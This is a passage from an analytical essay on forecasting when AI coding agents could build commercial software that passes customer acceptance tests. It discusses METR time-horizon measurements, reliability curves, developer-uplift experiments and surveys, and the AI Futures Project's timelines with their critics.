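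This distinction matters for the QA threshold because the customer's acceptance tests are hidden, so the AI cannot run them even if they take little effort to run. To benefit from the loop, it has to work out from the specification what the customer will test, and agents are not yet good at this. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) asked six coding agents to write test suites from the specifications of 165 applications, then checked the suites against versions of each program altered to break one requirement at a time. The agents could implement specifications that they could not test adequately. Such an agent may stop work with several requirements unmet because its program passes every test it thought of. That would also produce near misses like those in Zero2Repo.

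### Why 90% reliability is so much harder than 50%

Greenblatt forecasts that AI will handle tasks of years or decades at 50% reliability but only hours or days at 90%. He points out that the gap mostly reflects how well different tasks suit the AI, rather than the chance that it will slip up on any given task, so running the same agent again often won't help.

Suppose that 15% of projects taking a month or more contain a component that an AI cannot get right, perhaps because its faults appear only when hundreds of people use the system at once, and that the AI completes all the other projects, however long they are. It would then succeed on 85% of projects at every length above a month, so its 50% time horizon would be unlimited while its 90% time horizon would be under a month.

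This AI would pass QA if the required pass rate were 80% but fail if it were 90%, and it might keep failing for years if the missing ability improved slowly. Greenblatt thinks judgement is one such ability. He found that his agents set poor priorities and tended to stop before the work was finished, and he believes AI's judgement here is improving substantially more slowly than its general ability to work as an agent.

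The 15% also depends on which projects the forecaster includes. If the forecast covers only small business websites, perhaps 5% of them would contain something the AI cannot do, so the AI would also pass at a 90% threshold.

### Without an original to copy

Most customers order software because nothing suitable exists, and their requirements are seldom as complete as a working program. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) describes SWE-CoWork, a benchmark in which the agent must find the requirements itself. Its 101 assignments involve existing codebases at a simulated software company. For each assignment, 26 simulated colleagues hold scattered pieces of the requirements, and some of them disagree.

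Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra came first here, as they did on Zero2Repo. They passed about 63% of the tests for the required changes but fully completed fewer than 8% of the assignments. The work differs in other ways, so scattered requirements may not be the only reason for the low completion rate. But the rate is far below 15 out of 17, and the assignments pose a problem similar to the one with the online shop's terms and conditions.

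New software usually has to work with the systems a company already runs. The tool-hire website must take payments, update the stock system and perhaps send invoices to an accounting program from 2009. Agents that build a program from an empty folder avoid most of this integration work. The private company tasks that Specific Labs collected require it, because one change often affects several services at once. The best model resolved fewer than 40% of those tasks.

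Customers also keep asking for changes. In the benchmark SlopCodeBench, agents extend their own programs through 196 checkpoints across 36 problems. Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering* page reports that GPT-6 Astra, at its highest effort setting, passed the core tests at 69% of checkpoints. It passed every new test at 32% of checkpoints, but only 16% when tests carried over from earlier checkpoints also counted, so something older was broken at about half the checkpoints where the new features fully worked. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) applies a similar rule to real open-source projects, where each new stage must still satisfy all the earlier requirements.

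Poor structure may make this worse. In ProgramBench, the AI models tended to put a whole program into a single file with long functions, unlike the human-written originals. Newer models may write tidier code, but an all-or-nothing test of the first delivery does not reward it.

Finally, the buyer has to want the result. The test plans in ViBench can show that a customer can reserve a drill, but not that she finds the page clear enough to use. For this reason, the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released in October 2025, relied on human judgement. It gave AI agents the briefs and files from 240 real freelance projects, and evaluators decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work in place of the freelancer's.

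The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. That figure is a poor guide to software in December 2026, because the agents tested are over a year old and many of the projects involved animation, architecture or other design work. Evaluators also judged the work in place of the clients, who had already paid freelancers for it. The method would be a good test of the QA threshold if all the projects were software, the agents were current and the people who ordered the work decided whether to accept it.

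## Measuring the length of task AI can finish, and extending the trend

Benchmarks show what AI can build now, but a forecast also needs a rate of progress. Percentage scores measure that rate poorly because they have little room to rise once models pass nearly all of a benchmark. METR's time horizon instead measures an AI's ability by how long the tasks it can finish take people. It has no ceiling in principle, so forecasters can extend the trend to tasks that take people months. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project has called METR's benchmark the best one available for this purpose.

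### From timed tasks to a curve

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score each one. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. METR runs each AI agent on every task six times and records how often it succeeds.

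The horizon measures the difficulty of the task, not how long the AI works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

For each AI, METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the task's length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it as log(P/(1 − P)) = α − β log₂ t, where P is the chance of success and t is the human time. P/(1 − P) is the odds of success, so an 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1. The equation assumes that every doubling of the task's length divides the odds by the same factor. If h is the length at which the odds are even, the equation becomes

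P = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

where b, which equals β/ln 2, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is h, and the 80% horizon is the length at which P is 0.8.

tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform* that METR's 50% horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5 was 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon was 25 minutes. Fitting the curve to those two points gives a b of about 0.81 and predicts that GPT-5 would complete about 89% of ten-minute tasks and 39% of four-hour tasks.

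A 50% chance of success at a given task length is an average across tasks, and the chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### From one hour to 27 hours

In March 2025, the best public model had a 50% horizon of about an hour. GPT-5 passed two hours that summer. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours 50 minutes late in the year, a figure discussed in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026.

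By then METR was running out of long tasks, so it built a new suite. The November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It estimated that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people who attempted them.

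The results were weaker on tasks that need judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving, though. On evaluation design, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

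Philosophical arguments have little to do with QA, but designing an evaluation is similar to writing tests from a specification, and coding agents also did poorly at that in TestSuiteBench.

### Extending the line

If the horizon keeps doubling every d months from 27 hours, it will reach T hours in d × log₂(T/27) months. A work month of about 167 hours is 2.6 doublings away, and a work year of 2,000 hours is 6.2 doublings away.

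The table uses three doubling times. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) estimates a doubling time of 129 days, or about 4.2 months, from METR's data since 2023. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses the seven-month doubling time that METR originally found for 2019 to 2025.

| Doubling time | 50% horizon reaches a work month | 50% horizon reaches a work year |
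|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | After 9.5 months (September 2027) | After 22 months (October 2028) |
| 4.2 months | After 11 months (October 2027) | After 26 months (January 2029) |
| 7 months | After 18 months (June 2028) | After 44 months (July 2030) |

The forecast dates depend more on the choice of doubling time than on the starting point. If the true horizon today were half of METR's estimate, every date would be one doubling later, or 3.6 months on the fastest trend. Replacing that trend with the seven-month one adds 21 months to the forecast for when AI can finish a task that takes a person a work year.

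Extending the trend at its most recent rate would have worked well so far. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written after METR's January 2026 update, calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of AI companies' computing and could no longer grow so quickly. METR's figures showed no slowdown by November 2026, though the prediction also covers 2027.

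The fast rate may also apply only to work that a machine can check. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in several measures of AI ability and found it in three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warns that progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much.

### What higher reliability costs

Professional work requires more than 50% reliability, and the horizon shortens as the required reliability rises. If h is the 50% horizon and r is the 80% horizon divided by h, the formula gives a 90% horizon of h × r^1.58 and a 99% horizon of h × r^3.31. With h at 27 hours and r at one fifth, the 80% horizon is 5.4 hours and the 99% horizon is just under eight minutes.

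One fifth is close to GPT-5's ratio of 18%, but that model dates from August 2025. In early 2026, the highest 80% horizon METR had measured was about 1 hour 10 minutes and the highest 50% horizon was about 12 hours, a ratio of roughly one tenth. The table shows how much this lower ratio changes the result, still assuming a 50% horizon of 27 hours.

| Ratio of 80% to 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 90% horizon | 99% horizon |
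|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 9 hours | 4.7 hours | 42 minutes |
| One fifth | 5.4 hours | 2.1 hours | 8 minutes |
| One tenth | 2.7 hours | 42 minutes | 47 seconds |

The ratio is uncertain because the human times are surely inaccurate. A research note by METR (2026) examined the effect of these errors, which make the curve look flatter than it is. Very roughly, correcting for them might lower the best models' 50% horizons by 30% and raise their 80% horizons by 20%, which would change a ratio of one tenth to one sixth.

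The 99% column deserves very little trust. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could ruin the result. If one task in a hundred is impossible as written, even a perfect AI can't exceed 99%. The logistic shape is also only an assumption, and a curve that fits well near 50% can be badly wrong near 99%. A forecaster shouldn't conclude from this column that a model which can do 27 hours of work can't be trusted with ten minutes of it, but shouldn't assume that it can be, either.

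METR expects horizons at high reliability to follow a similar trend, since its 50% and 80% trends have been very similar. If they do, and the 80% horizon is one fifth of the 50% horizon, a customer who needs 80% reliability waits 2.3 doublings longer than one who needs 50%, or about eight months on the fast trend. If it is one tenth, the extra wait is 12 months. But between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew about fivefold while the best 80% horizon grew less than threefold. Those estimates are noisy, but if the two horizons are diverging, the wait will get longer.

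*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* rejects a fixed reliability standard because people also fail more often on longer tasks. It instead compares AI's success rate at each task length with that of METR's human testers. On that measure, AI would match people in roughly 2026 or 2027. METR has played down its data on human failures because the testers had weak incentives to persist with long tasks. A professional team with a contract has much stronger incentives, so the testers' success rate is probably too low a standard for QA. Still, comparing AI with people is sound, and the QA threshold also relies on a human comparison.

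### Are the hours right?

A time horizon is a statistical estimate, so different assumptions give different answers. In an October 2026 reanalysis of 228 tasks and 26 AIs, Nguyen and Fithian kept METR's basic idea but dropped the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Instead, they estimated the relationship between human time and difficulty from the data, using a flexible curve shared by all the AIs.

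The relationship between task length and difficulty was close to METR's assumption for most lengths but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task in METR's suite is hardly more difficult for an AI than a 2-minute one. Nguyen and Fithian note that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. To test their approach, they repeatedly fitted the curves to four fifths of the task families and predicted the results on the rest. Their two models were more accurate than the standard one on all twelve measures.

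This criticism affects older models most. The leading models passed 30 minutes before 2026, and beyond that length the relationship was roughly what METR assumed. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. They calculated an ability score that does not use hours, and it matched METR's chart almost exactly after rescaling. The chart may therefore be a good record of rising ability even where its labels in hours are misleading.

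Extrapolation is more exposed to the problem because tasks of 200 or 2,000 hours may not follow the pattern of tasks up to 30 hours. If long projects contain few difficulties that a 30-hour task lacks, the relationship between human time and difficulty could flatten again, and horizons would shoot up. If they need new abilities, such as keeping a design coherent for months, the relationship could steepen and the trend would stall. Existing data are not enough to determine which will happen. Another reason to distrust an estimated 99% horizon of eight minutes is that it falls in the flat region, where human time is a weak indicator of difficulty.

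The human times are also uncertain. METR typically has about four attempts per task, and for 29% of the 228 tasks it had no valid human times and used an expert's estimate instead. ErnestScribbler (2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

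A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so on the fast trend it shifts the forecast dates by only a little over four months. A 10% error in the doubling time shifts the date for tasks that take a work year by about two months. An untested possibility is that METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest testers. If so, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the doubling time could be wrong as well.

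### Few long tasks

When the best models had horizons of one to four hours, the suite had only 14 tasks in that range, according to *How to game the METR plot*. The task topics were public, so a company could train a model on similar problems, even by accident, and lengthen its measured horizon without making it better in general. In January 2026, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, still a small number. By May, METR was warning that the suite's measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

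*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) shows how uncertainty in horizon estimates can affect a forecast. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, and by March Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours instead. But the estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's figure in November was 27 hours, close to the January forecast.

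The November figure comes from harder tasks, so it doesn't prove that January's forecast was right and March's wrong. Such forecasts are hard to check when the tasks used for measurement change during the year. The new suite has longer tasks, but people rarely spend hundreds of paid hours on a benchmark, so the estimate of a 2,000-hour horizon will probably always depend on extrapolation.

### Clean tasks and messy work

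Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and an automatic score. METR reports that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judged the whole result. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon fell to about a sixth when maintainers judged its work instead of automatic tests.

METR's contractors also start without any knowledge of the project, like a new hire. A task that takes them 27 hours might take an employee who knows the code a fraction of that time. This matters a lot for maintenance, but less for a new website, since any team the tool-hire firm brought in would also be starting from scratch.

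Data from inside AI companies show much larger gaps. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections of METR's trend with how AI performs on real work at OpenAI and Google. The projected 80% horizon for September 2026 is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply horizons on real work of about 12 and 9 minutes. OpenAI's horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than projected.

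The 133-fold gap is probably too large, because Naam derived the 26.7 hours from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR itself measured a 50% horizon of 27 hours in November, so the 80% horizon should be several times shorter. If it is 5.4 hours, the gap with OpenAI's figure is about 27-fold. Some of the companies' real tasks may also have been impossible, as Naam discusses.

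A 27-fold gap is still almost five doublings, or 17 months at the fast rate of one doubling every 3.6 months. If the gap stays constant, a forecaster can add 17 months to the dates in the table. If it widens, as it seems to in the OpenAI figures, the fast rate does not apply to real work and the dates are too early by an unknown amount. Four months of data from one company cannot establish a trend, but a widening gap seems the most serious of the objections.

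*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a small independent check in which Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Because Epoch AI does research, the result is better evidence about work whose quality is hard to specify than about software.

### If computing power grows more slowly

AI companies have increased their computing power exponentially for years, which has very likely contributed to the trend. Whitfill and colleagues modeled how a slowdown in computing growth would affect it. In their model, an AI's horizon depends on the computing used to train it, multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Better algorithms come from experiments, which also need computing. When both kinds of computing grow at a steady rate, the growth rate of the horizon is proportional to the growth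 rate of computing, so if computing grows half as fast, the horizon takes twice as long to double.

They tested one part of this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models share the same algorithms but used different amounts of computing. Models that used more computing had longer horizons, in roughly the predicted pattern, though the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models.

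Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. With those projections, the 50% horizon would reach one month in 2033 instead of 2029, and the 80% horizon would reach that length seven years later than a simple extrapolation suggests. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins.

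Progress has since moved past their starting point. On the 3.6-month trend, the 50% horizon would reach a month in September 2027, before the projected slowdown. If the doubling time then rises to 7.2 months at the start of 2028, the 50% horizon would reach a work year in July 2029 instead of October 2028. The 80% horizon, if it is now 5.4 hours, would reach a work year in November 2030 instead of June 2029.

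The model assumes that computing, rather than researchers' labour, limits the search for better algorithms, so it rules out a large speedup from AI doing the research. Such a speedup may already be happening. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes METR's finding that AI capabilities at Anthropic advanced about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and that AI automation is probably the main reason the faster pace has continued. METR had to redact most of the evidence it found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how strong it is. If the finding is correct, automation could offset some or all of a slowdown in computing.

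### Which horizon corresponds to passing QA

No published horizon measures whether customers accept the software. Malo and colleagues likewise treat METR's horizons as evidence that AI can build more, but not that the result would meet a buyer's standard at an acceptable total cost. For the tool-hire website, the nearest equivalent to customer acceptance is an 80% horizon as long as the human team's project, with the customer's testers deciding what counts as success.

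Suppose a project is one long task that would take a human team 500 hours. If the 80% horizon is one fifth of the 50% horizon, an 80% horizon of 500 hours corresponds to a 50% horizon of about 2,500 hours. AI would reach that in November 2028 on the fast trend and in September 2030 on the seven-month trend.

METR would not necessarily count the website as a single 500-hour task, because several people could work on different parts at once. If it consists of 20 independent parts of 25 hours each, an AI must succeed on each part 98.9% of the time to complete all 20 in 80% of projects. By the formula, that takes a 50% horizon of about 4,600 hours, which the fast trend reaches only three months later than the horizon for a single 500-hour task. Splitting the work makes each task shorter but requires much higher reliability, and the two effects nearly cancel. However, the 4,600-hour figure depends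 on the least trustworthy end of the curve.

Two adjustments move the date in opposite directions. If the customer's testers shorten the horizon as much as METR's maintainers did, the date is about nine months later on the fast trend and 18 months later on the slow one. If a round of repairs fixes half of the rejected projects, a 60% pass rate at first delivery is enough to reach 80% in the end. The 60% horizon is about three times as long as the 80% one, so allowing repairs makes the date six months earlier on the fast trend. With both adjustments, the single-task version gives early 2029 on the fast trend and about April 2031 on the slow one.

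These dates apply to software that is about as difficult, hour for hour, as METR's tasks. Some commercial software is clearly easier for AI. The best model on Replit's ViBench already succeeds in most of its builds, and a human team would probably need far more than 27 hours for many of those products. Real work inside AI companies seems much harder. An evaluator who runs the full acceptance test could measure the relevant horizon directly by recording how many hours the human teams spend on each project and fitting METR's curve to the customers' decisions. With 22 projects the interval would be very wide, but the hours and decisions would both come from the kind of work being forecast.

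## Forecasting the automation of coding from measured speedups

A forecaster can't turn a time horizon into a date without knowing which horizon corresponds to the event. The AI Futures Project never settled this for Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its software engineers than its coding AI. In August 2026, its forecasters instead started giving the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers' work. An uplift of 2 means engineers finish their coding in half the time they would need without AI.

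### Three methods for one date

The project's model forecasts the growth of "effective compute", the computing used to train an AI, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Predicting when an Automated Coder will arrive also requires an estimate of how much effective compute it would take. Until August, the forecasters made this estimate by choosing a time horizon that they matched to an Automated Coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains that they were unhappy with this method because there might be no finite horizon that corresponds to an Automated Coder, and because forecasters disagree strongly about whether horizons will grow faster than exponentially, which can change the predicted date enormously.

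Uplift reduces both problems. The project's two candidate values for uplift at the milestone, 20 and 32, are less than one doubling apart, while the horizons that Kokotajlo and Lifland thought necessary in the spring differed by a factor of 125, or nearly seven doublings. The forecasters also expect uplift to stay closer to an exponential trend. The great weakness of uplift is that it is hard to measure, because nobody can observe how long an engineer's month of work would have taken without AI.

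The third method uses revenue, which is easy to observe but only loosely related to coding. The forecasters relate the leading AI developer's annualised revenue to its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, then guess what the company's revenue would be when it reached Automated Coder. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the index has risen by about 15 points a year. The forecasters expect revenue growth to slow soon and assume it will be five- to sevenfold a year. Todd (2026) calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in early 2026. But revenue also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company reserves for customers.

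Each forecaster runs the model once per method and takes a weighted average of the three probability distributions. If the weights are 50%, 30% and 20%, and the methods give chances of 60%, 50% and 40% that the milestone arrives by the end of 2028, the combined chance is 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.08, or 53%.

The three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement deserves only a little weight, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods and all three depend on the same forecast of effective compute. The forecasters say they tried not to look at the results while choosing their inputs but may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. Lifland had already seen the results of a simple uplift model when he chose his uplift figures.

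### A model with three numbers

That simple model is easy to work by hand. If u is the present uplift, U is the uplift at the milestone and d is the time in months that the gain (u − 1) takes to double, the wait is

months = d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

The formula subtracts 1 because an uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference. If uplift is now 2 and the gain doubles every five months, uplift will be 3 after five months, 5 after ten, 9 after fifteen and 17 after twenty.

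Kokotajlo's median estimates in August were u = 2, U = 20 and d = 5. The gain has to grow 19-fold, which takes 4.25 doublings of 5 months each, or about 21 months, so the forecast date is May 2028. In the table, only one number changes at a time.

| Present uplift | Doubling time of the gain | Uplift at the milestone | Wait from August 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 months | May 2028 |
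| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | 33 months | May 2029 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 2 | 7 months | 20 | 30 months | February 2029 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 months | September 2028 |

The milestone compares AI working without engineers to engineers working without AI. An AI that only just matched a company's engineers on its own would be far more productive alongside people who did the few tasks it was worst at, which is why the uplift can be as high as 20. In the full model, the uplift at that point is 32. The forecasters lower it to 20 in the simple version because the full model ignores that AI can do some coding tasks less efficiently than people.

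The full model gives somewhat earlier dates, at least with Kokotajlo's inputs. Its figure was December 2027, a month later than his overall median in August. One likely reason for the earlier dates is that, in the full model, the gain doubles faster as AI takes over the last coding tasks, and AI also speeds up the research that produces better AI.

These dates don't forecast when AI will pass a customer's QA. Coding takes up only part of a developer's week, so even an uplift of 20 might barely speed up the whole job. The tool-hire firm's website is much easier to build than the code inside an AI company, so AI might pass QA on such projects before any company had an Automated Coder. Unlike an AI company's engineers, though, the tool-hire firm may not know exactly what it wants built, which could make its QA harder to pass.

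### METR's experiments

The best evidence on uplift should come from experiments, and METR has run two. In the first half of 2025, it asked 16 experienced open-source developers to list tasks they planned to do on their own projects, then randomly allowed or banned AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had thought AI was helping, and on average they overestimated the speedup by about 40 percentage points.

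The tools in that experiment are now long out of date, so the slowdown no longer applies, but it does reveal a limit of the simple model. Taking 19% longer means an uplift of 0.84 and therefore a negative gain, which doubling can never make positive. If those developers were typical, exponential growth in the gain can only have started later.

In February, METR (2026) described a follow-up experiment that began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the original experiment finished tasks in 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new developers in 4% less. These figures correspond to uplifts of about 1.2 and 1.04. Both confidence intervals included zero effect.

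METR considers these results unreliable and probably too low. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged participation. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks for which METR had banned AI. Some developers did other work while an agent was running, so the hours they reported were unreliable.

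*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimates how much this selection could matter. The speedup in METR's data was about 6% overall and ranged from 5% to 25% depending on the tasks and developers. Assumptions that deliberately favour AI raise the estimate to 20%, still far below an uplift of 2. However, the tasks that developers never submitted may have had much larger speedups than any in the data. The experiment also tested late-2025 AI with developers outside the AI companies.

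Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound for the present uplift. If the uplift were actually 1.04, the simple model would give a date in spring 2030.

### What engineers report

Staff at AI companies report much bigger gains. A survey that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 gave a geometric mean uplift of 4. According to METR (2026), it was a Slack poll of 130 people. METR ran its own survey of 349 technical workers from February to April.

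METR's respondents said AI made them three times as fast (the median answer) but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question's wording. People with AI take on tasks they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but if the dashboard adds little to the project, counting a week saved overstates the benefit. Value is closer to the quantity the uplift model requires, so surveys about speed will tend to overestimate it.

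Even the value figures may be inflated. METR looked closely at seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported lower gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew how badly developers had judged their own speed in 2025. The sample was also far from random, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part.

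METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's February risk report criticised the company's surveys, citing the number of people surveyed, the framing of the questions and the difficulty of getting accurate answers of this kind. Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated that AI was multiplying AI researchers' labour by 1.7, which would suggest a somewhat higher figure for coding alone. He would radically shorten his timelines if staff really had become four times as productive, according to the title of one of his essays, listed in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*

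Output figures do not resolve the disagreement. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. According to a METR research note, the uplift for Anthropic's researchers is plausibly above a factor of two.

An uplift of 2 therefore seems a sensible estimate for AI companies in mid-2026. It is well above what METR measured with older AI and well below what Anthropic's staff reported. A forecaster who uses 4 should at least have a reason to think the staff were measuring value rather than speed.

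### How fast the gain is growing

The doubling time is even harder to estimate. Anthropic's surveys gave an uplift of 1.25 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and 4 for Mythos Preview the following April. The gain, which is the uplift minus one, rose twelvefold in seven months, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. But Mythos Preview was unusually capable for its date. The AI Futures Project corrected for this by using the date when Anthropic's long-term trend would have reached that capability, and got a doubling time of 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt had the sense that growth was slower.

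AI Futures Project argues that exaggeration by staff need not distort this estimate. If staff always reported three times the true gain, the true uplift would have risen from about 1.08 to 2, and the gain would still have grown twelvefold. The doubling time would look too short only if the exaggeration grew over time.

That is right, but the two surveys are hard to compare. The September figure is a median among staff selected from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, while the April figure is a geometric mean from a broader poll. The result also depends heavily on the small initial uplift. If the September uplift had been 1.5 instead of 1.25, the corrected doubling time would be almost five months.

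The forecasts in METR's survey imply slower growth. The median respondent put the uplift in value at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, so the gain doubled about every seven months. The same respondents predicted 2.5 for March 2027, which would mean a doubling time of more than 20 months. At that rate, the simple model would not reach an uplift of 20 until late 2033. Technical workers' predictions about their own productivity probably deserve little trust, but the exponential trend is also an assumption based on very few data points.

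### AI 2027 and its critics

The AI Futures Project became widely known in April 2025 for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI automates coding in early 2027 and is far better than the best humans at every mental task about a year later. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explains that 2027 was Kokotajlo's median for broadly human-level AI when work on the scenario began in 2024, but that his median had moved later by the time it was published. The scenario was never the whole team's median forecast, but the team still considered 2027 one of the most likely years. The most likely year can come well before the median when a distribution has a long tail of late dates.

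The forecast behind the scenario was of when the superhuman coder would arrive, a more demanding milestone than Automated Coder. Lifland's median was 2030 and Jurkovic's was 2028. They combined two methods. In the first, they extended METR's time-horizon trend. In the second, they estimated when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, then added time for each remaining gap between the benchmark and real work.

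Forecasters at FutureSearch used the second method too but reached a median of November 2033. Schwarz, who runs through their reasons, gives these estimates of how long each gap would take to close:

| Gap | FutureSearch | Lifland and Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Making large changes to very large codebases | 11 months | 3 months |
| Working from a vague description without ready-made tests | 18.3 months | 4.5 months |
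| Becoming far cheaper and faster than engineers | 13.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Unforeseen difficulties | 14.7 months | 4.3 months |

The differences add up to 39 months. FutureSearch thought that changing 20,000 lines in a codebase of 500,000 was a different kind of work from making small edits, and might need new training methods. It expected the cost of running AI to fall about tenfold a year, while the other forecasters had started from an estimate of about fiftyfold. It thought the most likely unforeseen difficulty was coordination, since a team of agents has to divide up the work and then fit the parts together.

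The largest disagreement was over feedback. Schwarz argues that if a task takes people six months, it is hard to see how researchers could build an AI to do it in much less than six months, because they would need that long to produce training examples or check the results. The argument is weaker where a machine can check the results, as when Opus 4.7 rebuilt the biology toolkit. It is still persuasive for work without such a check, since agents remain poor at writing tests from a specification and at collecting scattered requirements.

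For the QA threshold, a forecaster can drop most of the seven months for cost and speed, because the AI only has to be as cheap as a human team. The 14 months for feedback should stay in some form. Lifland and Jurkovic partly acknowledge this in their forecast, noting that progress on easily graded tasks had kept surprising forecasters while its real-world effects were smaller than expected.

A computational physicist who read the forecast's code in 2025 made a more basic objection, to the shape of the time-horizon curve. Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, that horizons would grow faster than exponentially. In the code, this meant that each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next takes 4.05, the next 3.65 and so on, and the sum of this endless series is 4.5/0.1, or 45 months. As a formula, with H₀ as the starting horizon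 and t in months,

H = H₀ × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58)

The horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting length, so even an AI that could only manage nanosecond tasks in 2025 would reach every possible threshold before 2030. When someone changed the starting horizon in the code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the median arrival date of the superhuman coder was still 2035. The physicist also objected that the forecasters had treated the 10% as certain, though it was one of the most important numbers in the model.

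The forecasters had two reasons for a curve of this kind. For a person, moving from one-month to two-month projects seems to require less new skill than moving from one-day to two-day projects. An AI that matched people on tasks of every length would in some sense have an infinite horizon, so a curve that reaches infinity is not absurd. These are reasons to expect some acceleration, but they don't justify 10% in particular.

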